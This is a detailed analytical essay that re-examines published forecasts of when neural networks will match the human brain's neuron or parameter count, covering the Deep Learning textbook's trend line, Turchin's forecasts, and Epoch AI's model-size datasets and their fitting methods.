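| All 20 | 0.098 | 3.1 | 2074 | ±3 years |
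| Without the 1958 and 1960 networks | 0.111 | 2.7 | 2066 | ±5 |
| Without the neocognitron only | 0.107 | 2.8 | 2069 | ±2 |
| Without all three | 0.162 | 1.9 | 2047 | ±3 |
| From 2006 on | 0.402 | 0.75 | 2025 | ±1.5 |
| Record-setting networks only | 0.102 | 3.0 | 2059 | ±4 |
| Record-setting networks from 1980 on | 0.065 | 4.6 | 2087 | ±10 |

The choice of networks affects the crossing date far more than errors in the counts do. The dates span 62 years, while most of the count errors would move a date by five years or less.

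The three earliest networks also mask one another's effects. Removing the first two brings the crossing date forward by eight years, removing only the neocognitron brings it forward by five, and removing all three brings it forward by 27. The neocognitron therefore has little effect while the first two networks are in the data, but it delays the date by nearly two decades in the eighteen-network fit, which leaves them out and is probably close to the textbook's own fit.

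There is a real case for a structural break in 2006, and so for using the line fitted from that year on. "Deep Learning" dates the current wave of research from 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found an efficient way to train deep belief networks. Researchers began to train networks on GPUs at about the same time. Both causes are independent of the data in the graph. If growth had continued at the rate of the post-2006 line, networks would have reached the brain's neuron count in 2025.

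But the steep slope also reflects a change in the kind of network on the graph. The two networks from 2006 had about 3,000 neurons each, fewer than LeNet-5 had eight years earlier. Most of the networks from 2012 to 2014 were among the largest of their time. A line from one group to the other therefore overstates how fast both typical and record sizes were growing.

Larger images account for some of the increase too. LeNet-5 took images of 32 × 32 pixels, and AlexNet took images of 224 × 224, which have 49 times as many pixels. In a convolutional network, a larger image requires more neurons even if the number of weights stays the same. AlexNet had 80 times as many neurons as LeNet-5, and much of that growth could have come from image size alone. Images are unlikely to keep growing at this rate until networks reach human size.

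The line through the record-setting networks from 1980 on reaches human size in 2087, later than any other in the table, which is surprising because these are the largest networks. The slope is low because the first record, the neocognitron, was so large for its time that no later network on the list exceeds it until 2009.

This result is weak evidence about the world's largest networks, because the graph in "Deep Learning" shows well-known systems from the history of the field and wasn't meant to list the largest ones. A study of record sizes would include a larger network from the 1990s even if it had no lasting importance, but this graph would leave it out.

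Forecasts that use only the first and last networks are just as unstable. Farmer and Lafond used this method for technology costs. Extrapolating the growth rate from the neocognitron to GoogLeNet gives a crossing date of 2075. Starting from the 1986 network gives 2038, and starting from the perceptron gives 2052. The perceptron now gives an earlier date than the neocognitron because it is much smaller and the final network is the same.

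All of these numbers also have wide statistical uncertainty. For the eighteen-network line, the 95% prediction interval includes 86 billion neurons at every date from 2038 to 2134. Uncertainty about the number of neurons in the human brain adds almost nothing to this. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) gives the usual range as 80 to 100 billion, and at a doubling time of 2.4 years, the line rises from the lower number to the higher one in about nine months.

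### Typical and largest networks in 2015

The book's line can also be checked against the networks that existed when the authors drew it. From 2015 to 2056 is 41 years, or 41 / 2.4 = 17.1 doublings. Seventeen doublings multiply size by about 131,000, and the remaining fraction brings the factor to about 139,000. The line's value in 2015 is therefore

86 billion / 139,000 ≈ 620,000 neurons

This is slightly less than AlexNet had in 2012. GoogLeNet had about 3.2 million neurons in 2014, seven times the line's value for that year, while the GPU multilayer perceptron of 2010 had a twentieth of the line's value for its date. A least-squares line passes through the middle of its data, so it roughly tracks the typical size of a notable network.

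Forecasting when typical networks will reach human size is different from forecasting when the first one will. The book's statement that artificial networks will not have as many neurons as the brain until at least the 2050s sounds like a forecast for the first one. But if we start from GoogLeNet, which is on the book's graph, and keep the book's doubling time of 2.4 years, a network reaches human size in 2049.

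The gap between the two forecasts stays at about seven years only if the largest networks grow at the same rate as typical ones. If one company spends far more than everyone else, the largest network can become much larger while typical sizes barely change, and a line fitted to typical networks would not predict this.

Later figures from the 2010s also lie above the line. Supercomputers of the time could train networks of about 16 million neurons, according to a 2018 paper by Mocanu and colleagues that Turchin cites. The book's line is at about 1.5 million in 2018 and does not reach 16 million until 2026. The 16 million figure is a limit on what was feasible, not the size of a particular network, so it is closer to an estimate of the largest network size than of the typical one.

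Ordinary networks may also have been above the line. A programming textbook from Packt includes exercises for readers with ordinary computers, and it puts the networks in them at between one million and about ten million neurons. The line reaches those sizes in 2017 and 2025. This is weak evidence because the book is undated.

### The authors' qualifications

The forecast explicitly assumed that no new technology would allow faster scaling. Mocanu and colleagues proposed such a technology, a method for training networks in which most of the possible connections are missing. They estimated that it could raise the limit on network size from 16 million neurons to 80 billion, almost as many as in the human brain. At the book's rate of growth, that increase would take more than 29 years.

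It is harder to say what would count as a new technology. *Deep Learning* attributes past growth to faster processors, the arrival of GPUs, better connections between computers and better software for distributing work among them. Each was new at some point during the period the line covers, so the condition must mean technologies that speed up growth beyond what such improvements had already achieved. But if any faster growth counts as proof of a new technology, an early crossing could never show that the forecast was wrong.

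The condition also leaves out money. A company can build a larger network with existing technology by buying more computers, and a trend from a period of small academic budgets tells us little about how much companies will later be willing to spend. Liu quotes Minsky explaining why he gave up on large random networks after the 1950s. Minsky had concluded that the idea was either bad or would need thousands or millions of neurons, and he could not afford to build such a machine.

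A second qualification would instead make the date later. *Deep Learning* says that biological neurons may compute more complicated functions than artificial ones, so brains may be effectively larger than the graph suggests. If one biological neuron were worth ten artificial ones, the target would be ten times as large and the book's line would reach it eight years later, in 2064. If one were worth a thousand, the line would reach the target in 2080.

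### The case for the authors' choice of data

These twenty networks were a reasonable choice for an introductory textbook. Students would see many of them again in later chapters, and the graph correctly showed that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s were tiny compared with even simple animals. This is true whichever line we fit to the data.

The long period is also a defensible basis for a 40-year forecast, because interest in neural networks has come and gone. Liu dates the first decline from about 1965 to 1985 and describes another between 1990 and 2010, when much of the research community disappeared with little explanation. In 2016, nobody could be sure that the boom would last, and a forecast based on the networks since 2006 would have assumed that it would continue at the same pace.

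The weakness in this defence is that "Deep Learning" attributes the trend to improvements in hardware and data, but many of the networks were far smaller than the hardware allowed. The echo state network of 2004 had 1,000 neurons, less than a tenth as many as the neocognitron of 1980, although computers had improved by several orders of magnitude since then. Its designers chose a size that suited their problem. A line fitted to networks like this reflects both the growth of computing power and researchers' choices about which problems to study.

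A forecast of what computers would make possible should have used the largest networks of each period, while a forecast of what researchers would typically use should have drawn on a broad sample. The textbook's graph does neither consistently, and the chapter gives no rule for selecting networks. The 2050s were a reasonable reading of the graph, but an equally defensible choice of early networks would have given the 2040s or the 2070s.

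## Alexey Turchin's forecasts: human size in 2021, 2024 or the 2030s

Turchin's 2018 article gives 2021 as the date when networks reach human size by neuron count, 35 years earlier than the line in the textbook "Deep Learning". Turchin's networks double in size every four months, compared with every 2.4 years in the textbook. A second calculation, based on parameters, gives about 2024. Each calculation fits a line to only two data points.

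### The earliest plausible date

Turchin estimated how soon "dangerous AI", meaning AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, could plausibly appear, rather than the most likely date for human-level AI. He compared this to bridge safety, where the useful number is the earliest time the bridge might collapse, not the median time. Safety researchers who prepared for the median date would have a 50% chance of being too late, so Turchin suggested planning for the date by which the probability of such AI reaches 5%.

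This aim is sensible for planning, and it is a good reason to take fast trends seriously. But picking the earliest of several forecasts biases the result toward early dates. If a forecaster has five independent trends, each equally likely to give a date that is too early or too late, the chance that the earliest date is too early is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

The summary table in the 2018 article lists the IBM date of 2021 as a "first 5 percent" date and the Google date as a median. It gives the Google date as 2025, although the text has 2024. The article does not explain how either trend could yield a probability. Experts in a survey can state the probabilities needed for a 5% date, but a line through two network sizes gives only a date.

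Turchin also pointed out that different methods gave similar dates. For example, he cited Shakirov (2016), *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, for human-level AI between 2021 and 2026. Shakirov relied on test results, such as the error rate in an image-recognition contest, which fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015. These results may be evidence of rapid progress, but they do not confirm the trends in network size.

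### Google's networks and the date of 2024

The parameter forecast starts with Google's one-billion-parameter image network of 2012, which became famous for learning to recognize cats. It ends with a language network of about 130 billion parameters, which Turchin dates to 2016. Turchin describes the growth as 100-fold in five years, or 0.4 orders of magnitude per year. The second network was still 2.89 orders of magnitude short of 100 trillion, so the remaining time is

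2.89 / 0.4 = 7.2 years

Counted from the start of 2017, this gives early 2024.

The dates in the article would support an earlier forecast. Growth from 1 billion parameters in 2012 to 130 billion in 2016 is 130-fold in four years, and at that rate networks reach 100 trillion in mid-2021. A 2017 forum comment, worded almost identically to the article, used the same two networks and forecast 2022. At 100-fold growth in five years, a network would have had only 13 trillion parameters by then.

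Five years is the better interval between the two networks. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues) first described the cat network in December 2011, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues) described the larger one in January 2017.

A straight line fits any two points exactly, so each point has the maximum leverage of 1. The fit leaves no residuals from which to estimate an error, so a prediction interval can't be calculated. Testing the line requires data from another network.

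In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset*, Ni, Pearce and colleagues (2015) reported preliminary results from a 15-billion-parameter image network that they trained at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. This is close to the line through Google's two networks, which is at about 20 billion for that date. A least-squares fit to all three networks crosses 100 trillion parameters at the start of 2024, so adding the Livermore network hardly changes the forecast. This is some evidence that the largest networks grew steadily between 2012 and 2017, although the third network was not Google's.

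Choosing other endpoints changes the date considerably. AlexNet, the image network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had 60 million parameters, far fewer than the cat network. In the next table, each starting network is dated to the start of 2012 and each final network to the start of 2017.

| First network | Last network | Growth per year | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat network, 1 billion | Google's largest, 130 billion | 2.6 times | 2023 |
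| Cat network, 1 billion | Best-performing version, 68 billion | 2.3 times | 2025 |
| Cat network, 1 billion | Google's translation version, 8.7 billion | 1.5 times | 2038 |
| AlexNet, 60 million | Google's largest, 130 billion | 4.6 times | 2021 |
| AlexNet, 60 million | Google's translation version, 8.7 billion | 2.7 times | 2026 |

Replacing the cat network with AlexNet makes the forecast two and a half years earlier, because a smaller first network makes the line steeper. AlexNet was closer to the normal size for its time. Le and colleagues wrote that their cat network was more than ten times as large as other large networks, which had around 10 million parameters. Starting with the cat network therefore made Turchin's forecast later, which may be surprising in a search for the earliest date.

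The final network is a bigger problem. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small gating network chooses a few of many sub-networks, or experts, to process each word. Because most experts were not used for any given word, Shazeer and colleagues could add more without adding much computation. Their largest network had 131,072 experts but needed only about 8 million multiplications per word, outside its output layer. The best earlier network on a standard language test had 151 million parameters and needed 151 million multiplications per word. Shazeer's network was about 900 times as large but used about a twentieth as many multiplications per word.

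As the team added experts, the model's predictions improved up to 68 billion parameters but got worse at 137 billion, possibly because too few of the experts were active. Turchin mentions diminishing returns but not this decline.

Turchin also writes that Google was using the 130-billion-parameter network for Google Translate, but the paper does not support this. That network predicted words in news articles, and the networks that Shazeer and colleagues built for translation had 8.7 billion parameters. They compared these with an existing Google translation network of 278 million parameters, which was smaller than the cat network. If the forecast had used that translation network as its final point, the line would slope downwards and never reach human size.

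### IBM's chips and the date of 2021

The neuron forecast uses TrueNorth, an IBM chip whose circuits imitate neurons that send brief electrical pulses. In *A Scale-Out Scale-up Synaptic Supercomputer (NS16e-4)* (2017), Dharmendra Modha, who led the project at IBM, announced a machine with 64 of these chips and just over 64 million neurons. He compared it with a system of 256 neurons from six years earlier.

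This is eightfold growth every year, since 256 × 8⁶ is about 67 million. At that rate, IBM's machines would reach 100 billion neurons three and a half years later, at the end of 2020. Turchin rounded the growth to one order of magnitude per year and wrote that human size could come "as early as 2021".

The news article that Turchin cites, *IBM’s Artificial Brain Has Grown From 256 Neurons to 64 Million Neurons*, was less definite. It reported that Modha expected 10 billion neurons by 2020, which depended on a new generation of chip manufacturing, and it gave "before 2025" as the date for 100 billion. Ten billion had been the project's goal for years, and Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* described that goal in 2014, when IBM introduced the TrueNorth chip.

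IBM also published intermediate sizes, including those in Modha (2016), in *Mighty oaks from little acorns grow*. They show where the growth came from.

| Date | Neurons | What IBM had built | Doublings since previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 256 | One prototype core | |
| August 2014 | 1 million | One chip with 4,096 cores | 12 |
| March 2016 | 16 million | 16 connected chips | 4 |
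| June 2017 | 64 million | Four 16-chip systems in one case | 2 |

Twelve of the eighteen doublings came from going from a prototype to a full chip. Each core on the 2014 chip had 256 neurons, as many as the entire 2011 prototype. A prototype only has to show that the design works, so its size is weak evidence of how large a network IBM could have built in 2011. A product also goes from one core to a full chip only once in its development.

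Without the prototype, growth from 2014 to 2017 was about 4.3-fold a year. That trend implies nearly 13,000 neurons in August 2011, about 50 times as many as the prototype had, and reaches 100 billion in mid-2022. Dropping the prototype lowers the estimated growth rate a lot but delays the forecast by only about a year and a half.

The last doublings are also questionable. According to IBM engineers, whose explanation Modha included, the 2017 machine held four separate 16-million-neuron systems working in parallel, so the largest single system was no bigger than in March 2016. If we count only single systems, growth from 2014 to 2017 was 16-fold, and the crossing date moves to 2026.

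Counting everything in one case makes the total depend on how much equipment a customer buys. About 1,500 of the 2017 machines would have had 100 billion neurons in total, so an organization with enough money could have reached the human count immediately, without better chips.

More fundamentally, these numbers describe hardware capacity. Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature*, calls the chip an "inference engine", meaning that it runs networks that have already learned their task. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory described the machine's processing power as "equivalent" to 64 million neurons when unveiling it. Neither description implies that anyone had trained a network of that size, which would have been four times the limit that Mocanu and colleagues estimated for training on supercomputers.

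If capacity were the right measure, IBM had already come close to human size in 2012. In *Compass*, Preissl, Wong and colleagues described software that simulated TrueNorth on an ordinary supercomputer. Their abstract, quoted in Daily Kos' *IBM simulates 530 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses* (2012), reports a simulation with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses that ran 388 times slower than real time. The headline refers to a larger run with 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as in a human brain.

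Turchin left out "very large simulations" because their results were less impressive. That rule is reasonable for a forecast about useful networks, but it should also exclude the TrueNorth machine, which he included for its number of neurons rather than for anything a network of that size had done.

The growth also stopped soon after the second point. DatacenterDynamics' *US Air Force, IBM unveil world’s largest neuromorphic digital synaptic supercomputer* shows that the 64-million-neuron machine was unveiled only a year after it was announced. In May 2019, Modha still gave the total after ten years of work as 64 million. Eightfold annual growth would have produced a machine with about 3.6 billion neurons by then.

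### The revised forecast for image networks

In the 2021 version of the article, Turchin drops the IBM calculation and calls Google's cat network an outlier. He instead uses the ImageNet leaderboard, which ranks networks by their accuracy in recognizing images. He starts with AlexNet, at 60 million parameters, and ends with the two largest 2021 networks he mentions, at 14 billion and 2.4 billion. He describes this as growth of 50 to 250 times in eight years and concludes that networks will reach 100 trillion parameters in 10 to 15 years, in the mid-2030s.

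The conclusion is right for only one of the two networks. Growth from 60 million to 14 billion is 233-fold, or 2.37 orders of magnitude in eight years:

2.37 / 8 = 0.296 per year

The larger network was 3.85 orders of magnitude short of the target. At 0.296 orders of magnitude per year, closing that gap would take 13 years, so the crossing date is 2034. The smaller network, at 2.4 billion, was 4.62 orders of magnitude short. Growth from 60 million to 2.4 billion is only 40-fold, or 0.200 orders of magnitude per year, and at that rate the crossing would take 23 years and fall in 2044. The range should have been 13 to 23 years.

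Turchin also dates the starting point, AlexNet, to 2013 instead of 2012. Correcting this makes the interval nine years and moves the crossing dates to 2035 and 2047.

The revised date is later than 2024 because Turchin changed the final network from a language network to a 14-billion-parameter image network. That change alone would have delayed the forecast to 2051. Replacing the cat network with a smaller first network offset part of the delay, just as removing the cat network made the forecast earlier in the Google calculation.

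The 14-billion-parameter network is probably V-MoE, a 14.7-billion-parameter model from *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021). It is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its expert layers use two of their 32 experts for each piece of an image. It took less computation to train, and was slightly more accurate, than the network that then held the ImageNet record. Its size is therefore a poor guide to how quickly researchers were building networks that use all their parameters.

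*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* describes V-MoE as the largest vision model its developers knew of, but the Livermore network of 2015 was slightly larger. A line from that network to V-MoE is almost flat and never reaches human size. The Livermore network was an early experiment, and most surveys of important image networks would probably omit it, but a forecast of record sizes would have to include it. As a data point, it supports steady growth up to 2017 but suggests no growth in the largest image networks between 2015 and 2021.

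The 2021 version still includes the 2018 sentence predicting a 100-trillion-parameter network around 2024 if the best networks continue to grow at the same speed. That sentence originally followed the calculation from Google's two networks, but in the 2021 version it follows a calculation that gives the mid-2030s. The only new support nearby is a remark that a few companies had announced that they could train networks of up to 100 trillion parameters, which is again a statement about capacity.

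### GPT-3 as an outlier

A separate part of the revised article does contain an argument for 2024. It uses the same five language models as the worked example at the start, from Karpathy's text generator to Megatron-Turing. Turchin estimates that the GPT models alone grew by about two orders of magnitude a year, but he treats GPT-3 as an outlier and adopts a slower rate of one order of magnitude a year. In October 2021, Megatron-Turing was 2.28 orders of magnitude short of 100 trillion parameters. At the slower rate, models would reach that size in early 2024.

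The arithmetic is correct, and rejecting the faster rate was prudent. The GPT models grew by 1.67 orders of magnitude a year, or about 47-fold. Extending that trend from GPT-3 gives a crossing date of January 2022, three months after Megatron-Turing appeared.

Whether GPT-3 is an outlier depends on which trend it is compared with. It fits the GPT series almost perfectly, because growth was about 1.7 orders of magnitude a year both from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In the five-model fit, GPT-1 is further from the line than GPT-3 is, and excluding GPT-3 only moves the crossing date from spring 2024 to late 2024.

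The more important change came after GPT-3. Megatron-Turing appeared 17 months later and was three times as large, so model size grew about 2.2-fold a year. A line through those two models reaches human size in 2028. Two models are as weak a basis for a forecast here as in the Google calculation, but these were the latest on the list, and they suggested that growth had already slowed to about a third of the rate Turchin assumed, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

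Turchin also mentioned rumours that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. These rumours could have justified checking the forecast again later, but they were not an additional data point.

### The forecasts that failed

The forecast of 100 billion neurons by 2021 failed, as did Modha's expectation of 10 billion by 2020. No developer is known to have fully trained a network of 100 trillion parameters by 2022 (the forum comment's date), 2024 (the date in both versions of the article) or 2025 (the date in the 2018 summary table). The dates from the image networks, 2034 and 2044, are still in the future.

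In a note at the start of the 2021 version, Turchin conceded that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, "became clearly not true". He moved the earliest time for dangerous AI to around 2025 and, allowing for uncertainty, to "before 2030". He also explained that the original article, published in the journal *Futures* in 2019, was more cautious about dates because reviewers had recommended removing them in case they encouraged governments to pursue AI.

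According to the note, an earliest time is not a prediction of when AI will arrive. This is a fair defence of the forecasts about dangerous AI. An event with a 5% chance of happening by 2021 will usually not have happened by then, so its absence is only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

The defence works less well for the network sizes, because Turchin presented 2024 as the result of continuing an observed growth rate, and network sizes can be checked against that rate each year. A forecaster could still include such rapid growth as an unlikely possibility, but would need to estimate how likely it was to continue. Turchin warned that trends in general could be expected to last a few years but not 10 or 20. By that standard, the extrapolation to 2021 was reasonably short, but the one to the mid-2030s was too long.

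## Epoch's parameter datasets of 2021 and 2022: fitting method and the break around 2018

Turchin's forecasts used between two and five networks each. The 2021 dataset that Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón compiled for Epoch AI has 139 networks, and Villalobos, Sevilla and four colleagues analysed an expanded version in 2022. With so many points, removing one network usually changes the line very little. The choice of years still matters a great deal. Lines fitted to different parts of the 2022 data reach 100 trillion parameters as early as 2026 and as late as 2089.

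### What the 2021 dataset contains

The compilers chose systems they considered notable for having more than 1,000 citations, an award or historical importance. If a publication described several versions of a model, they usually recorded the main one or the largest. Most of the systems are neural networks, but the list also includes statistical translation systems and other programs that learn from data. Epoch AI dates 114 of the 139 systems to 2000 or later and the other 25 to the previous half-century.

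The compilers acknowledged biases in their selection. They had more information on academic systems than on commercial ones, and they favoured papers in English and systems they found interesting. They also tended to include models that researchers had built to test how large a model could be, because the parameter counts were easy to find. If such models became more common over time, this bias would make growth look faster than it was.

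They estimated by eye that model sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018, for language, vision and games alike. Language models then grew faster, doubling in size every four to eight months. (Another passage in the same article gives three to five months.) Their growth rate thus rose from about 0.2 orders of magnitude per year to between 0.45 and 0.9.

Epoch found no such break in 2011–12, when deep learning took over image recognition. However, the neuron counts in the "Deep Learning" textbook rise steeply in those years, perhaps partly because images were getting larger.

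### An exponential fitted on the wrong scale

The trend lines in the article's first graphs were wrong. A reader said that the lines for games and for the "other" category did not look like the best fits and seemed to depend too much on the largest recent models. The reader guessed that the software was measuring the distance between each point and the line in parameters instead of in logarithms of parameters. The authors agreed that this was probably the cause. They had drawn the lines with Altair, a plotting library, which had fitted an exponential curve to the raw sizes.

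The mistake is easy to make because an exponential curve looks straight on a logarithmic graph however the software fits it. Vega's *Regression Transform*, which documents the software underlying Altair, states that all its fitting options, including the exponential, use ordinary least squares. It does not specify the scale on which the software measures the gaps between the data points and the curve.

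Three invented networks show how much this matters:

| Date | Actual parameters | Straight line fitted to the logarithms | Exponential fitted to raw sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 million | 320,000 | 1,000 |
| 2010 | 10 million | 100 million | 10 million |
| 2020 | 100 billion | 32 billion | 100 billion |
| Slope per year | | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Crossing date | | 2034 | 2027 |

The raw fit passes almost exactly through the last two networks but gives the first only a thousandth of its actual size. That gap is 999,000 parameters, which is tiny next to the 2020 network. The logarithmic fit misses the 2020 network by a factor of three, or 68 billion parameters. Squared, this gap is nearly five billion times as large as the raw fit's gap at the first network, so a raw fit avoids it even if that means fitting the first network badly.

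Early points therefore have almost no effect on the raw fit. If the 2000 network had 10 million parameters instead of one million, the logarithmic fit would cross in 2038 instead of 2034, while the raw fit would still cross in 2027.

Some guides to curve fitting recommend the raw scale. SciPython's *Least-squares fitting to an exponential function* warns that taking logarithms gives more weight to small values, but says the difference is usually minor. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, suggests a correction that weights each squared gap on the logarithmic scale in proportion to the value. For the three networks, this correction gives a slope of 0.36 and a crossing date in 2028.

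This advice suits laboratory measurements whose errors are about equally large in absolute terms. An instrument that is always accurate to within one unit gives relatively poor readings of small quantities, so those readings should count for less. Network sizes vary by factors instead. A designer in either 2000 or 2020 could easily have built a network ten times as large as usual, but the departure in 2020 would have involved far more parameters. The logarithmic fit is the better choice here because it measures departures as ratios, which are comparable across the whole period.

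The authors corrected the graphs and revised their doubling-time estimates. They had made the original estimates by eye, so the software error did not affect them directly, but a misleading line on a graph can easily influence such estimates.

### Should the line use only record-setting models?

In another exchange under the article, a reader suggested keeping only models that were the largest in their category when they appeared, so that the fit would forecast the largest model's size instead of the average.

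Sevilla agreed that this would be useful. It would keep small systems such as CURL, a game-playing program from an academic laboratory, from pulling the line down. But Sevilla warned that a fit to record-setting models is very sensitive to noise, because "one early outlier" can completely alter the result.

An early outlier distorts a fit more in a list of records than in an ordinary dataset, because it also excludes every later model that fails to exceed it. In Epoch's data, Word2Vec, a language system that the 2022 paper dates to 2014, had around 10 billion parameters, far above the trend for language models of its time. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were much smaller, so neither would count as a record. Growth from Word2Vec to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, was about 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, and at that rate language models reach 100 trillion parameters around 2034. Without Word2Vec,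 a line through GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 reaches 100 trillion in January 2022.

There is a good argument for leaving out Word2Vec. It is a word embedding, essentially a table that stores a list of numbers for each word. The program looks up only the rows for the words in a given sentence, so nearly all the parameters go unused. The 2022 paper treats it as an outlier for this reason. But the same argument applies to the largest system in the 2021 dataset, a Facebook recommendation system with 12 trillion parameters, and to a lesser extent to mixture-of-experts models. A forecaster who excludes Word2Vec for its design needs to apply the same rule to these recent large systems.

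Sevilla proposed bootstrapping as a remedy. In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) had already applied it to records. They wanted to know when quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain problems faster, could break a common form of encryption. This depends on how many qubits (basic units of information) the computer has and how often its operations fail.

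Sevilla and Riedel started with 39 machines built between 2007 and 2020 and drew 1,000 resamples. Within each one, they kept only the machines that set a record for qubits or for low error rates, and fitted a line to each set of records. The order of these steps matters because a resample has a 36% chance of missing any particular machine, and when an early record-holder is missing, machines it had beaten become record-holders. If they had picked the records first, those machines could not have entered the fit.

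The median date for breaking the encryption was early 2050, and the middle 90% of the resamples ranged from mid-2039 to mid-2058. They ignored the scatter around each line because the uncertainty from it was much smaller than this spread. They also tested the method on past data, and nine of the ten later values it tried to predict fell within the 90% range.

Their range still depended on choices that resampling cannot test. Fitting all the machines instead of only the record-setting ones gave much later dates, since most machines were not meant to set records. Starting the fit in 2014, when machines with more than two qubits appeared, gave much earlier dates. Sevilla and Riedel had a reason to consider that starting date, but they acknowledged that the apparent acceleration might be noise.

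Sevilla did not plan to apply the method to the parameter data at the time and invited others to try. The method would have shown how much the forecast depended on systems like Word2Vec. It could not have corrected for a large model missing from the data, which was a concern because the dataset was a list of notable systems and was not meant to include every record.

### The 2022 analysis

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) describes the expanded dataset of 238 systems. Each system had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, improved on the best result for a relevant task, or was used somewhere important, such as in a major search engine. The dataset included only the largest model from each paper.

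They found that growth accelerated sharply in mid-2018. The next table shows their main results. R² is the share of the variation in log size that the fitted line accounts for, and the "gap" is the range from 20 to 70 billion parameters, which contains very few models.

| Period and models | Systems | Range of sizes (parameters) | Slope (orders of magnitude per year) | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
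| 1952–2018, all | 109 | 10 to 30 million | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 30 million to 2 trillion | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, below the gap | 102 | 30 million to 20 billion | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022, above the gap | 27 | 70 billion to 2 trillion | 0 | 209 months | 0.00 |

An R² of 0.31 means a model's date accounted for less than a third of the variation in log size after 2018. If the dates were spread evenly over the four years, the typical gap between a model and the line was about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 35. With so many systems, the slope can still be accurate, but the line is a poor predictor of any particular model's size.

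A summary on Epoch's website, *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (2022), gives a doubling time of minus 14.2 months for the models above the gap, while the paper gives 209 months. The summary uses the middle of the three values that the paper prints in brackets after its main estimate. Both figures come from a slope close to zero, so neither is evidence of a trend. The doubling time becomes very large as the slope approaches zero and turns negative when the slope does.

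The paper and the summary also both report growth of seven orders of magnitude between the 1950s and 2018, but the paper reports another five in the following four years and the summary reports four. New data cannot explain the difference, because both tables have the same sizes at either end. From 30 million to 2 trillion parameters is a 67,000-fold increase, or 4.8 orders of magnitude, which rounds to five. A slope of 0.9 over four years gives 3.6, which rounds to four.

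Four orders of magnitude is the better figure for how much the trend rose. The range in the table exaggerates growth because it runs from a fairly ordinary size for 2018 to the largest models of the later period. Google's cat network already had a billion parameters in 2012, and going from that to 2 trillion is an increase of only 3.3 orders of magnitude in ten years.

Before 2018, parameter counts grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude per year in all four categories (language, vision, games and other). Afterwards, growth was fastest in language and in the "other" category, which includes speech recognition and models that combine text with images. This was true even with the models above the gap excluded. Vision models grew at a moderate pace, while growth in game-playing systems slowed. A forecast from the combined data therefore depends on how many systems of each kind the dataset includes.

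### From 2026 to 2089

The table does not give crossing dates, but we can calculate them. For the first three rows below, the starting point is 30 million parameters in mid-2018. Reaching 100 trillion from there takes 6.52 orders of magnitude, or 21.7 doublings. At the pre-2018 rate, this gives

21.7 × 39.1 months = 847 months, or about 71 years

and a crossing date of 2089. The ranges use the lowest and highest doubling times that Villalobos and colleagues give for each period.

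| Growth rate | Doubling time | Crossing date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 39.1 months | 2089 | 2084 to 2092 |
| 2018–2022, all models | 4.2 months | early 2026 | late 2024 to 2026 |
| 2018–2022, below the gap | 8 months | end of 2032 | 2031 to 2036 |
| 1952–2022, endpoints only | 22 months | 2033 | |

The paper gives no slope for the whole period, so the last row uses only the smallest and largest sizes. Growth from 10 parameters in 1952 to 2 trillion in 2022 is 11.3 orders of magnitude in 70 years, or 0.161 per year. At that rate, the remaining 1.7 orders of magnitude would take 10.5 years.

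The result of this method depends heavily on which system comes last. The 2022 table stops at 2 trillion parameters, so it evidently leaves out the 12-trillion-parameter recommendation system in the 2021 dataset. If the line ends at that system instead, the crossing date moves from 2033 to 2026.

The date of 2089 is also less certain than its narrow range suggests, because it depends on the year in which the fit starts. In the 2021 article, the compilers estimated a doubling time of 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2016–18, about half the 39 months in the 2022 table. The 2022 fit begins in 1952, and the slow growth of the early decades makes the line less steep. At the faster rate, models would reach 100 trillion parameters between 2051 and 2062, close to the date in the "Deep Learning" textbook.

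The starting year also affects how large the break looks. Villalobos and colleagues write in the web summary that growth became ten times faster in 2018, but it became roughly five times faster when compared with the rate from 2000 to 2018. By either comparison, the pre-2018 rate is a bad guide to the years immediately after 2018.

The 2026 date comes from a line through typical notable models. A line that starts at the largest model of 2022 and rises at the same rate would reach 100 trillion parameters in mid-2024. Turchin's article gives almost the same date, but this is weak confirmation because both datasets include GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing.

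### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

The largest models did not grow continuously after 2018, as a straight-line fit with a slope of 0.9 implies they did. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model, researchers published many models larger than 70 billion parameters and many smaller than 20 billion, but few in between. Derek Jones was the first to notice this gap.

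Villalobos and colleagues tested whether the gap could be a coincidence. They fitted a single exponential trend with random scatter to the data, used it to generate 10,000 artificial datasets with the same dates, and measured the widest gap in each. The chance of a gap as wide as the real one was about 1 in 100,000.

That number overstates how remarkable the gap is, because the simulation assumed one growth rate for the whole period since the 1950s, which contradicts the paper's own finding of a break in 2018. A very low probability could mean only that this assumption is wrong. The test gave a probability of 2% for language models alone and 23% for the "other" category.

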